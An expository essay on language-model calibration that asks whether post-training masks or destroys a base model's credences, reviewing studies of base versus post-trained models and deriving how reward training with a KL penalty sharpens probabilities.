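# Whether post-training destroys a language model's credences or only masks them

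## What is a model's credence, and what would count as masking or destroying it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which produces a base model, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, which produces an assistant. Base models tend to be well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the answers to which they assign a 70% probability are right. Assistants are usually overconfident, but researchers can get better calibrated confidence estimates from them by rescaling their outputs, asking them how sure they are, or reading their internal activity. It is an open question whether these estimates are the base model's own degrees of confidence, still present even though the output has changed, or whether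 the later training produced them.

### From logits to assistants

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, giving a token with logit z the probability exp(z) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Temperature rescaling divides every logit by the same constant T before the softmax. A T above 1 flattens the distribution and lowers confidence, while a T below 1 sharpens it. Before it produces the logits, the network also computes a hidden state, a long vector of numbers, at each layer and token position. A researcher can train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict some quantity from these vectors.

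A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in existing text. All later training is post-training. In supervised instruction tuning, developers collect requests with good answers and train the network to predict those answers token by token, which is the same objective applied to different text. In preference training, people mark which of two answers is better, and developers push the network towards the preferred kind, either through a reward model that imitates those judgements (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or without one (direct preference optimization, or DPO). Further reinforcement learning may reward answers that a program can check, such as the result of a calculation. Once training uses rewards, token probabilities become whatever earns a higher reward and are no longer forecasts of text, as Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out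 in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024). The post-trained model is the network that results from whichever of these stages were used.

### Calibration and its neighbours

Calibration is an idea from forecasting. The statistician Philip Dawid counted a weather forecaster as calibrated if, for every number t, it rained on a fraction t of the days with a forecast of t. The usual summary for language models is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The best possible score is zero. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early and much-cited study from Anthropic, uses ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. Other choices of bins can give other results.

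A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful, for example by announcing the yearly average chance of rain every morning. Such a forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so a drop can come from an improvement in either or both.

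### Why next-token training rewards calibration

Developers train base models to minimise log loss, also known as cross-entropy: at each position the model incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, and suppose that in text of this kind A follows 70% of the time. A model that gives A the probability q has an average loss of

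L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The derivative is zero at q = 0.7, where the expected loss is 0.611. If the model gives A 50%, the expected loss is 0.693. At 90% it is 0.765, and at 99% it is 1.389, because the loss is so large when B follows. This loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest at the true probability. Squared error is another. Giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one is not a proper scoring rule, because a model that samples its answers would score 0.3 + 0.4q on average, which keeps rising until q reaches 1.

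The two-answer case proves less than it seems to, because it assumes that a model can set q separately for every question, which no network can do. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) constructs a small dataset on which logistic regression, a simple statistical model, reaches its lowest possible log loss and is still badly miscalibrated. The paper then proves a more modest result, that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of its output probabilities would lower a strictly proper loss. For example, a predictor whose 80% predictions come true only 60% of the time fails this condition, because changing every 80% to 60% would lower its loss.

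A large network could learn a remapping of this kind with a little extra machinery, and long training on an enormous body of text should already have produced the gain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by multiplying the probability of every output above a certain threshold by a factor s and renormalising. The slope of the loss at s = 1 equals, in size, the model's miscalibration at that threshold, so a model at a minimum has none there. This is a weaker result than a low ECE, which covers all levels of confidence. For real networks, both arguments also assume that training brings the loss on new data near its minimum. That assumption failed for an earlier generation of image classifiers. Developers trained them so hard on small datasets that the loss on new images was no longer near its minimum, and the classifiers were overconfident.

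### Calibration over meanings

The argument so far concerns single tokens, but a single token is the whole answer only in special formats such as multiple choice. Asked for the capital of France, a model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and its confidence in Paris is the total probability of all these answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, estimate that total by sampling. For each question, they draw 50 answers at temperature 1, group those with the same meaning, and take the largest group's share as the model's semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where the largest group holds 70% of the samples, that group is the right answer 70% of the time.

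They ran over 650 such evaluations on base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately in a word or a sentence. Small base models did as well as large ones, whereas Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with size. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, mostly towards overconfidence. Within a single lineage, Mistral-7B and a version with supervised tuning only, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than a version also trained with DPO. Base models were also miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering, but they were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer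 was almost always right, even though far from all of the samples reached it.

Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument about easy improvements from tokens to meanings. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when it cannot lower its loss by shifting probability towards or away from all wordings of its top answer, by an amount that depends on that answer's share. To make such a shift from the first token, a network must estimate the spread of its own answers before writing one. A base model should therefore be calibrated wherever it can easily predict that spread from the question alone. To test this, they trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to output the spread directly, in each of three answer styles. Calibration error was low where the add-on's predictions were close. Its predictions were inaccurate for step-by-step answers and for the smallest model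 answering in sentences. The evidence consists of fifteen data points on one dataset, and some links between the theorem and actual training remain conjecture.

This account gives no reason to expect calibrated outputs once developers stop training a model on log loss, but it also gives no reason to think that the internal estimate disappears along with the calibration. However, the estimate is of the network's own answers. If preference training changes how often the network gives each answer, an estimate that remains accurate must have changed too. Post-training could therefore preserve the mechanism that produces the estimate without preserving the base model's numbers.

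*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of scientific question answering, describes the evidence for semantic calibration as limited to short answers and treats long, multi-step reasoning as an open question. Log loss also pulls probabilities towards the frequencies of text, which contains many falsehoods, so Nakkiran and colleagues would expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. But Kadavath and colleagues had found their large base models well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, provided the prompt listed the possible answers with letters.

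### A working definition and three hypotheses

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, between 0 and 1. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) think it plausible that language models have credences, but they judge the current evidence inconclusive and warn that the usual experiments might fail to measure credences even if they exist. Philosophers also disagree about what a state must do to count as a credence. The experiments can still use a working definition, in which the base model's credence in an answer is the total probability it gives to all wordings of that answer, at temperature 1 and in a fixed prompt format. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the answer's letter. A model's stated confidence, which it gives in words or numbers when asked, is a separate quantity and may differ from this probability.

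The format is fixed because one network can give rather different probabilities for what a person would regard as nearly the same question. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell markedly, even in their largest base model. Anyone who claims that post-training changed a credence therefore needs to show a larger change than a new prompt would have caused.

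Let b(x) be the base model's credence in a particular answer to question x. Post-training masks this credence if the network still carries b(x) for each question but its output no longer shows it directly. A single rule for all questions can then recover b(x) from the post-trained model's outputs or hidden states. Post-training destroys the credence if no such rule exists. Replacement is a kind of destruction in which the network holds a different credence in place of b(x).

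In the simplest kind of masking, post-training applies one strictly increasing function to every credence, so that 60% comes out as 85% and 80% as 97%. Inverting the function recovers the original credences. In the simplest kind of destruction, credences of 50% and 90% both come out as 99%, and the hidden states no longer distinguish them. Replacing the base model's credences with new ones can be an improvement, for instance if post-training corrects a misconception the base model learned from its training text. Replacement can also be deliberate. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) presents a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model when the agreement among its sampled answers tracks their correctness. A model trained this way could have excellent calibration even if none of it came from the base model.

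The rule that reads the credence back must also be limited. Hidden states encode the question, so a sufficiently powerful rule could work out the base model's answer from scratch and would "recover" the credence from almost any network. A fair rule is either too simple to compute that answer itself or clearly outperforms a control given only the question.

### Presence, match and use

Three different findings can pass for evidence that a credence has survived.

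A presence test checks whether anything in the post-trained network separates right answers from wrong ones. A probe passes if its AUROC on new questions is well above 0.5. The experimenter needs an answer key but doesn't have to run the base model. One weakness is that the probe may have learned how hard questions are in general, and little about the particular model. Kadavath and colleagues raise this possibility about their own classifier, which they trained to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly.

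In a match test, the experimenter runs the base and post-trained models on the same questions and, for each question, compares the recovered number with b(x), the base model's credence in the same answer. The test doesn't use the answer key, because the target is b(x) even where the base model is wrong. Only this comparison can distinguish masking from replacement. A probe trained on correctness can pass the presence test under either hypothesis, and as its predictions become more accurate, they may move further from b(x) on questions the base model got wrong.

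A model uses its internal number if a low value causes it to decline, hedge or check its work. Hofweber and colleagues illustrate the difference between carrying information and believing something with a dictionary and with animal tracks in snow. A person can learn about the local wildlife from the tracks, but the snow has no beliefs. A correlation between a probe's output and the model's hedging would not show that the model uses the number, because the difficulty of the question could be driving both. The experimenter has to alter the number and see whether the behaviour changes.

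Masking, as defined above, requires a match with the base model's credences, but it doesn't require the post-trained network to use them. The network could therefore retain traces of every one of those credences without using any of them.

### Ten questions

A small example shows the difference between calibration and a match. Models A and B give the same answers to ten questions. Model A is 90% sure of five answers and 50% sure of the other five, while Model B is 70% sure of all ten. Each question stands for a hundred like it, so that the counts are whole numbers.

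| | Confidence of A | Confidence of B | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions 1–5 | 90% | 70% | 450 of 500 |
| Questions 6–10 | 50% | 70% | 250 of 500 |
| All ten | 70% on average | 70% | 700 of 1,000 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but their predictions differ by 20 percentage points on every question. Under a rule to answer only when more than 80% sure, model A answers half the questions and model B answers none. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) makes the same point about hospitals, where two predictors may each be well calibrated for the decision at hand and still recommend different treatment for many patients.

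Suppose A is a base model, and post-training raises all of its confidences to 99%. An engineer sees that only 70% of the answers are right and maps 99% to 70%, producing model B, which gives every answer 70% confidence. In *CalArena*, a large comparison of recalibration methods, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) say that a constant prediction like this is the easiest way to calibrate any classifier, but that it removes the classifier's ability to discriminate. They therefore rank methods by the Brier score, where lower is better, and A scores 0.17 to B's 0.21. A also has a better AUROC, which measures discrimination, at about 0.74 compared with 0.5 for B.

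Even with those measures, the inference is not valid in general. Suppose a third model, C, gives the same answers again. It assigns 90% to the 250 right answers among questions 6–10, and to 200 of the right answers and all 50 wrong answers among questions 1–5. It assigns 50% to the rest. Of C's 500 confident answers, 450 are right, and of its 500 unconfident answers, 250 are right, as with A. C therefore has the same ECE, Brier score and AUROC as A, even though the two models differ by 40 percentage points on half of the questions.

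Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show that such a disagreement can be resolved. If two models disagree substantially on many cases, we can use the outcomes in those cases to prove at least one model wrong and improve it. Here, all 250 answers to which A gives 90% and C gives 50% are right, so both forecasts were too low. This procedure produces better forecasts, but it doesn't help us find out which forecasts the base model made, because it moves forecasts towards the truth and would correct the base model's errors too.

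Restoring a model's calibration also restores its credences if the base model was perfectly calibrated and post-training turned each credence into a new confidence by a one-to-one function, leaving the answers unchanged. Suppose a credence of 80% became a confidence of 97%. The questions now at 97% are the same ones that were at 80%, so 80% of their answers are right, and correcting 97% to the observed accuracy gives back 80%. Without the one-to-one link, correcting calibration may not recover the credences, and a calibration curve cannot show whether the link holds. Kadavath and colleagues found that dividing one post-trained model's logits by 2.5 largely repaired its calibration, and took this as a hopeful sign that good calibration "can survive some forms of finetuning". Calibration may well have survived in that model, but finding out whether the credences did would require comparing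 its rescaled probabilities with the base model's, question by question.

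## How much does post-training change a model's probabilities?

Kadavath and colleagues found an overconfident post-trained model in 2022, but most later work starts from a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, before and after post-training, and plotted accuracy against the probability the model gave to each answer letter. The ECE rose from 0.007, which is close to perfect, to 0.074 after post-training.

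That result comes from one model on one benchmark, and OpenAI disclosed too little about the model's training for outsiders to say which stage was responsible. Developers have published few such results since. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of the evidence therefore comes from much smaller models that anyone can download in both base and post-trained versions.

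### Which stage does the damage?

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effects of the training stages by doing the post-training themselves. They tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, on one of two sets of instructions with responses. An OpenAI model had generated the first set, Alpaca, from 175 human-written examples, and volunteers had written the second for the OpenAssistant project. They measured calibration on MMLU, on predicting the next token of ordinary text, and on completing the names of people and things in Wikipedia sentences.

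Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and in almost every set-up it worsened further with each pass over the data. Alpaca did more harm than OpenAssistant's volunteer-written data, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the lack of variety in machine-generated text. The one exception came after a single pass over the OpenAssistant data, when the model was better calibrated on MMLU than LLaMA itself, but two more passes undid the gain. The model may have improved at first because it had become better at following the instructions in the prompt.

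Zhu and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to the model they had tuned on Alpaca, and were surprised to find no significant further loss of calibration. This result is weaker than it looks because, to save computing power, they used LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small number of additional ones. In their instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA had kept the loss of calibration small, often around 0.001 for an extra pass. Reinforcement learning may have looked harmless because LoRA limited how far it could change the model. It also started from a model whose calibration had already suffered.

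Nakkiran and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their Mistral lineage, where DPO did more harm than supervised tuning. Tuning harmed the model in Zhu and colleagues' study even though it used log loss, perhaps because several passes over a small, uniform set of instructions left the model's loss on new data well above the minimum. Zhu and colleagues also measured something different, the probability of a single next token, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues measured how often sampled answers agreed in meaning. So a training stage's length, data and number of trainable weights may matter more than its name. Model families with published checkpoints for each stage, such as Olmo 2, allow a more direct comparison.

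### The same model with and without the chat format

Post-trained models normally receive text in a chat format, with special markers around each turn, while base models receive plain text. When the two are compared, an effect of the format could therefore look like an effect of training. To separate these effects, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of models on MMLU in three conditions: the base model with a plain prompt, the post-trained model with the same plain prompt, and the post-trained model with the chat format. In each condition, they recorded the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D.

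Across the six pairs, post-training raised ECE by an average of 0.131 and accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points. The chat format added a further 0.027 to ECE and 1.1 points to accuracy. The changes varied widely between models, as these three pairs show. Each cell gives the ECE, with the accuracy in brackets.

| | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
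| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 (74.0%) | 0.080 (78.6%) | 0.109 (79.3%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 (67.7%) | 0.240 (69.8%) | 0.242 (73.0%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 (49.5%) | 0.384 (57.0%) | 0.421 (58.1%) |

Since a new prompt can shift a model's probabilities without any training, the effect of the chat format gives a rough yardstick for the effect of post-training. In the two Qwen and two Gemma pairs, post-training did several times as much as the format. In the two Llama pairs the effects were about equal, and for the 70B model the format did slightly more. On this evidence, post-training changed the Llama models' calibration about as much as putting the question differently did. (Part of the format's effect seems to arise because models are more confident in answers presented as their own.)

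Gemma 3 4B is at the other extreme. A model that gave 100% to one option on every question and was right 58.1% of the time would have an ECE and a Brier score of 0.419. In the chat format, Gemma's ECE is 0.421 and its Brier score is 0.416, so it is almost completely certain of nearly every answer, even though it gets more than four in ten wrong.

This reading assumes that the scores cover only the option each model ranked first. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe them as covering all four options, but that can't be right for Gemma, because its reported Brier score is higher than about 0.36, the maximum possible at its accuracy if all four options were averaged. This affects comparisons with GPT-4, for which OpenAI plotted all four options. For a model that is always certain, counting all four options halves the ECE, since three quarters of the data points are then options to which the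 model gives almost no probability. GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 might well have been considerably higher if only its top-ranked option had been counted, as seems to have been done for Gemma.

### When accuracy stays the same

In most of these pairs the post-trained model was also somewhat more accurate, which may justify part of its extra confidence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) reports two cases in which the extra confidence was not justified. The study compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU and two easier sets of multiple-choice questions, ARC-Easy (school science) and CommonsenseQA (common sense). Besides ECE, it measured the entropy of the answer probabilities, scaled from 0, when one option has all the probability, to 1, when the options share it equally.

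On MMLU, Qwen's accuracy was 71.8% before post-training and 71.7% after, while its entropy fell from 0.43 to 0.13 and its ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.213. Mistral's accuracy went from 59.6% to 59.7%, and its ECE from 0.012 to 0.223. Llama's accuracy increased more, from 64.1% to 68.4%, and its ECE rose much less, from 0.005 to 0.059. ECE rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, though the increases on ARC-Easy were small.

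Both research groups tested Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report an ECE of 0.066 for the base model, while Proskurina and colleagues report 0.005. That gap is larger than the effect of post-training in either study, and it must come from the prompts and the way each group computed the probabilities. Even so, post-training increases ECE by nearly the same amount in both studies, 0.051 in one (with the plain prompt) and 0.054 in the other. Differences measured within one set-up therefore seem more trustworthy than the absolute ECE values.

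Proskurina and colleagues also give some results for individual questions. On CommonsenseQA, post-training lowered the entropy on about 95% of questions for Qwen, 98% for Mistral and 81% for Llama. On the remaining fifth, Llama's answer probabilities became more spread out. Dividing all of a model's logits by one constant below 1 would have lowered the entropy on every question, except where the options were exactly tied, so Llama's post-training must have done something besides uniform sharpening. For Qwen, the base and post-trained models chose the same answer on at least 1,104 of the 1,200 questions, so post-training changed how strongly the model favoured an answer much more than which answer it favoured.

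### Confidence and ranking can move separately

Extra confidence affects discrimination only if it changes how the answers rank by confidence. Two studies of longer outputs show that post-training can change this ranking, and that the change does not always make discrimination worse.

*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) compares base and post-trained versions of two code models, OpenCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, on short Python programs. A program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests, and the model's confidence is the average probability of the program's tokens. After post-training, both models were more confident in programs that failed. OpenCoder's average confidence rose from 0.869 to 0.922 on failing programs and by a similar amount on passing ones, so the ranking of programs by confidence hardly changed. Its AUROC went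 from 0.523 to 0.509, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.091 to +0.065.

Post-training made DeepSeek-Coder's confidence a slightly better guide to which programs were wrong, though it also increased the model's confidence in wrong programs. The base model's AUROC was 0.439, which means it tended to be more confident in programs that failed. Post-training raised the AUROC to 0.565, and the interval for the gain, from 0.045 to 0.209, excludes zero. But 0.565 is still not much better than guessing, and the average token probability is a poor stand-in for a credence. That average mostly reflects how predictable the code is line by line, whereas a credence in a solution would have to add up the probabilities of all the ways of writing it.

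In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) examined models that reason at length about mathematics problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct further in three ways on the same problems. In supervised tuning, it learned to predict correct solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it was rewarded when its final answer was right. In on-policy distillation, it wrote its own solutions while the larger model supplied target probabilities for each token. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been post-trained, so the study shows how further training changes confidence but not how far the resulting confidence is from a base model's.

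Li and colleagues measured a model's confidence by how concentrated its next-token probabilities were. They first measured it before the model had written anything, and checked whether it predicted which problems the model would solve. The average AUROC over four benchmarks was 0.594 for the starting model, 0.644 after distillation, 0.526 after supervised tuning and 0.320 after reinforcement learning. On the largest benchmark, which has 500 problems, the AUROC after reinforcement learning was 0.255.

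The reinforcement-learning model's AUROC of 0.255 on those 500 problems is far enough below 0.5 that its signal is reversed but still informative. Reversing the ranking would give 0.745, slightly more than the distilled model's 0.734. Li and colleagues instead take the low AUROC as a sign that the reinforcement-learning model is worse at judging difficulty. The first token of a solution is rarely part of the answer, so the measure may reflect how the model tends to open its solutions more than any credence about the result.

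The results differed once the models had finished their solutions. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and compared a vote among all of them with a vote among the most confident tenth. The selective vote raised the reinforcement-learning model's average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% but lowered accuracy for the other two models by about five points. On competition problems, the distilled model was less confident at the start of wrong solutions than at the start of right ones, but more confident at the end. Three training methods applied to one network thus produced three different relations between confidence and correctness, and the relation also depended on where in the text confidence was measured. A single correction is therefore unlikely to work for all three models.

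### Sensitivity to wording

If a model's probabilities express a credence in an answer, they should not depend much on how someone phrases the question. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested this on the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, using 1,000 questions from each of two collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For each question they drew 12 answers. They either drew all 12 from a single wording or spread them over two, three, four or six paraphrases. They took the spread in meaning among the answers as the model's uncertainty and used AUROC to check whether it separated right answers from wrong ones. (They call the result calibration, but it is discrimination.)

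With a single wording, the base model scored 0.875 on TriviaQA and the chat model 0.792. With six paraphrases and two answers to each, the base model scored 0.881 and the chat model 0.836. On Natural Questions, the base model stayed at about 0.78 and the chat model rose from 0.681 to 0.731. Averaging over wordings therefore closed roughly half of the gap between the models on both datasets, without training or access to the base model.

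Cox and colleagues also calculated how much of the total spread came from differences between paraphrases rather than between answers to the same paraphrase. With two paraphrases, the share was 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model on TriviaQA, and 26% and 32% on Natural Questions. For a model that ignored wording entirely, it would have been about 17%. The chat model had the larger share in every comparison, although with six paraphrases the difference shrank to about one percentage point. Cox and colleagues conclude that the chat model is more sensitive to wording, and suggest that post-training may make a model overfit to particular strings of tokens.

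A less drastic explanation is that post-training may only change the scale of the logits. Suppose a base model gives an answer 55% under one wording and 45% under another, with the rest going to a single alternative. If post-training multiplies the logits by ten, those figures become 88% and 12%. The model's answer now seems to depend heavily on the wording, although only the scale has changed. Averaging the two wordings still gives 50%. This would explain why the chat model gained so much from paraphrases while the base model gained almost nothing. It would also support the masking view, since the original uncertainty could still be recovered from the outputs by asking the question several times. Cox and colleagues did not test the two explanations against each other, which could be done by artificially sharpening the base model's probabilities and checking whether it becomes as sensitive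 to wording as the chat model.

### How much of the change is warranted?

A calibrated model's average confidence in its answers equals its accuracy. If post-training makes a model 3.7 points more accurate, its average confidence should also rise by 3.7 points. A post-trained model that kept all of the base model's credences would be underconfident, so some change from them is an improvement. It is hard to say how much, because part of the accuracy gain may come from handling the multiple-choice format better, without any new knowledge of the subject.

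Even when accuracy stays constant, a model's average confidence over all the questions can't separate justified changes in its credences from inflation. Qwen2.5-7B answered almost exactly as many MMLU questions correctly after post-training as before, so a higher average confidence was not justified. But a model can keep the same score if it corrects fifty answers and gets fifty others wrong that it used to get right, and changes to its credences in the fifty corrected answers are then justified.

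All of these studies measure outputs, mostly in aggregate. ECE with ten equal bins puts probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 in the same bin, and a user would hardly notice the difference, but the logit gap between an answer and a single rival is about 4.6 in the first case and 9.2 in the second. Gemma 3 4B's near-certainty about almost everything is equally compatible with a network that has collapsed all its credences into one and with a network whose logits still rank the questions in the base model's order but are stretched so far that the probabilities all round to 100%.

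## Why are the probabilities sharpened, and can rescaling undo it?

Post-training methods give some reason to expect stretched logits rather than collapsed credences. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, made the basic argument in a 2023 online discussion of OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4.

### Saying yes and believing yes

Suppose a model is 80% confident that the answer to a question is A and 20% confident that it is B. Someone who asks an assistant that question wants to hear A every time, or better still "probably A", rather than B one time in five. Christiano argued that a model trained to give highly rated responses should therefore put all of its probability on the best response. If it has to choose between "yes" and "no", it should say "yes" whenever yes is even slightly likelier, so its probability of saying "yes" no longer matches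 its credence in that answer. Likewise, a person who is 60% sure that a shop is open, and may only answer yes or no, will say yes every time they are asked. On this view, OpenAI's plot of the post-trained GPT-4 shows how the model chooses answers, and the credences behind those choices may be as good as before.

Another participant replied that the two probabilities ought to match on plain yes/no questions. The facts alone don't determine whether an essay or an expression of doubt is a good response, but a sound reward for a yes/no answer should depend only on whether it is correct. If the probabilities still differ, the participant argued, either researchers are reading the wrong probability or the reward fails to encourage factual answers.

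The reply would be right if developers rewarded models with a proper scoring rule, but a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is not one. If a model has a credence p above one half in A and answers A with probability q, its average reward keeps rising until q reaches 1, even though calibration worsens once q passes p. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) accordingly predicts overconfidence from such rewards, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes them as an incentive to guess when uncertain. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a general conflict of this kind between the gradients for accuracy and for calibration error.

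A small change to the reward would make the model's answer probabilities match its credences. *Narrow Decision Models* describes a scheme in which the model samples an answer and earns 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave that answer. A right answer given 90% probability earns 0.1, a right answer given 60% earns 0.4, and a wrong answer given 90% earns −0.9. Suppose there are two answers, "yes" and "no", and the model says "yes" with probability q but has credence p that "yes" is right. The average training update to q is proportional to p − q, so q settles at p. The scheme follows the gradient of the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. Whether a model's chance of saying "yes" matches its credence therefore depends on the reward, and even a reward based only on factual correctness can make the two differ.

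### The optimum under a KL penalty

Taken literally, Christiano's argument predicts a model that is always 100% certain. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) derive the same result for whole texts. If training only maximises the average reward, the optimal model puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text.

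Developers usually resist this collapse by adding a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. The divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved. It is the average, over texts that the new model writes, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the price of moving away. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum in a few lines. Let π₀(y) be the old probability of a response y, π(y) the new one and R(y) the reward. The probabilities must add up to one, which brings in a Lagrange multiplier λ, the same for every response. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

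R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0,

and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the old probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward. In a comparison of two responses Z cancels, so the new odds are the old odds times exp(difference in reward/β).

Real training may have no explicit penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that in practice a penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. The formula can still be a fair guide without a penalty. Under the natural policy gradient, an idealised form of reinforcement learning, the log odds between two responses change at a constant rate equal to the difference in their rewards. After training for time t, they have changed by t times that difference, which is the same formula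 with t in place of 1/β.

### Two answers and a calibrated base model

Now take questions with two possible answers, and a calibrated base model whose credence in A is p. Assume that the model in training can't tell apart questions with the same p, so that it must treat all of its 60% questions alike. Among those questions, A is right 60% of the time and earns 0.6 on average, while B earns 0.4. In general the difference in reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and therefore

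new odds of A = p/(1 − p) × exp((2p − 1)/β).

With p = 0.6 and β = 1/3, the old odds are 1.5 and the factor is exp(0.6), or about 1.82, so the new odds are 2.73, a probability of 0.73. The table shows the result for three credences, the effect of dividing the log odds by T = 2.5, and the result of training with a much smaller β.

| Base model's credence | Trained with β = 1/3 | The same, rescaled with T = 2.5 | Trained with β = 0.05 |
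|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.988 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.9999985 |
| 0.95 | 0.996 | 0.91 | 0.9999999992 |

The value β = 1/3 is chosen so that T = 2.5, the temperature in Kadavath and colleagues' experiment, fits near p = 0.5, and is not taken from a real training run. Near p = 0.5, the log odds of p are close to 2(2p − 1), and training adds (2p − 1)/β, so it multiplies the log odds by about 1 + 1/(2β), which is 2.5 when β = 1/3. The multiplier is smaller at higher credences, falling to 1.9 at p = 0.95, because the added term cannot exceed 3 while the log odds have no upper limit. A temperature that is right near p = 0.5 therefore overcorrects the most confident answers, and rescaling returns 0.91 instead of the original 0.95.

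This illustration is idealised, since real questions have more than two possible answers, real base models are only roughly calibrated, and training seldom reaches its optimum. But in the illustration the new probability always rises with p, so anyone who knew β could invert the formula and recover every credence exactly. By the working definition, the credences are therefore masked. Temperature rescaling is a rough version of that inversion.

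Korbak and colleagues interpret the general formula as Bayesian inference, with the old model as the prior and the factor exp(R(y)/β) as the evidence. We shouldn't apply that interpretation to credences about the answer. In the two-answer case the factor is computed from p itself, so a rise from 60% to 73% reflects no new evidence about the question, and treating the 73% as a credence would count the same evidence twice.

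Sharpening also accounts for a detail of GPT-4's calibration that puzzled another participant in the 2023 discussion. After post-training, the model was much better calibrated at confidences of 10–40% than at 60–90%, which Christiano's argument did not seem to explain. OpenAI's plot covers four options per question. Suppose one option has credence p and the other three share the rest equally. At p = 25%, all four are tied, and multiplying the logits by a constant preserves the tie. Multiplying them by 2.5 raises a credence of 30% to 38%, 40% to 65%, and 50% to 84%. If the original credences were calibrated, options now at 38% would be off by 8 percentage points, and those now at 84% by 34 points.

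### When the output no longer determines the credence

The inversion works because the difference in reward depends only on p, so it fails if the reward also depends on style. Suppose p is 0.6, β is 1/3, and raters like the style of answer A enough to add 0.2 to its reward. This bonus adds 0.6 to the log odds, and the model now gives A 83%. A credence of 66% with no bonus would also have led to 83%, so an observer who sees only the output can't tell which credence produced it. A penalty of 0.4 instead would lower A to 45%, and the model would give B the higher probability even though its credence still favoured A. An observer with access to the reward for each answer could subtract the effect of style. The hidden states might also represent credence and style separately.

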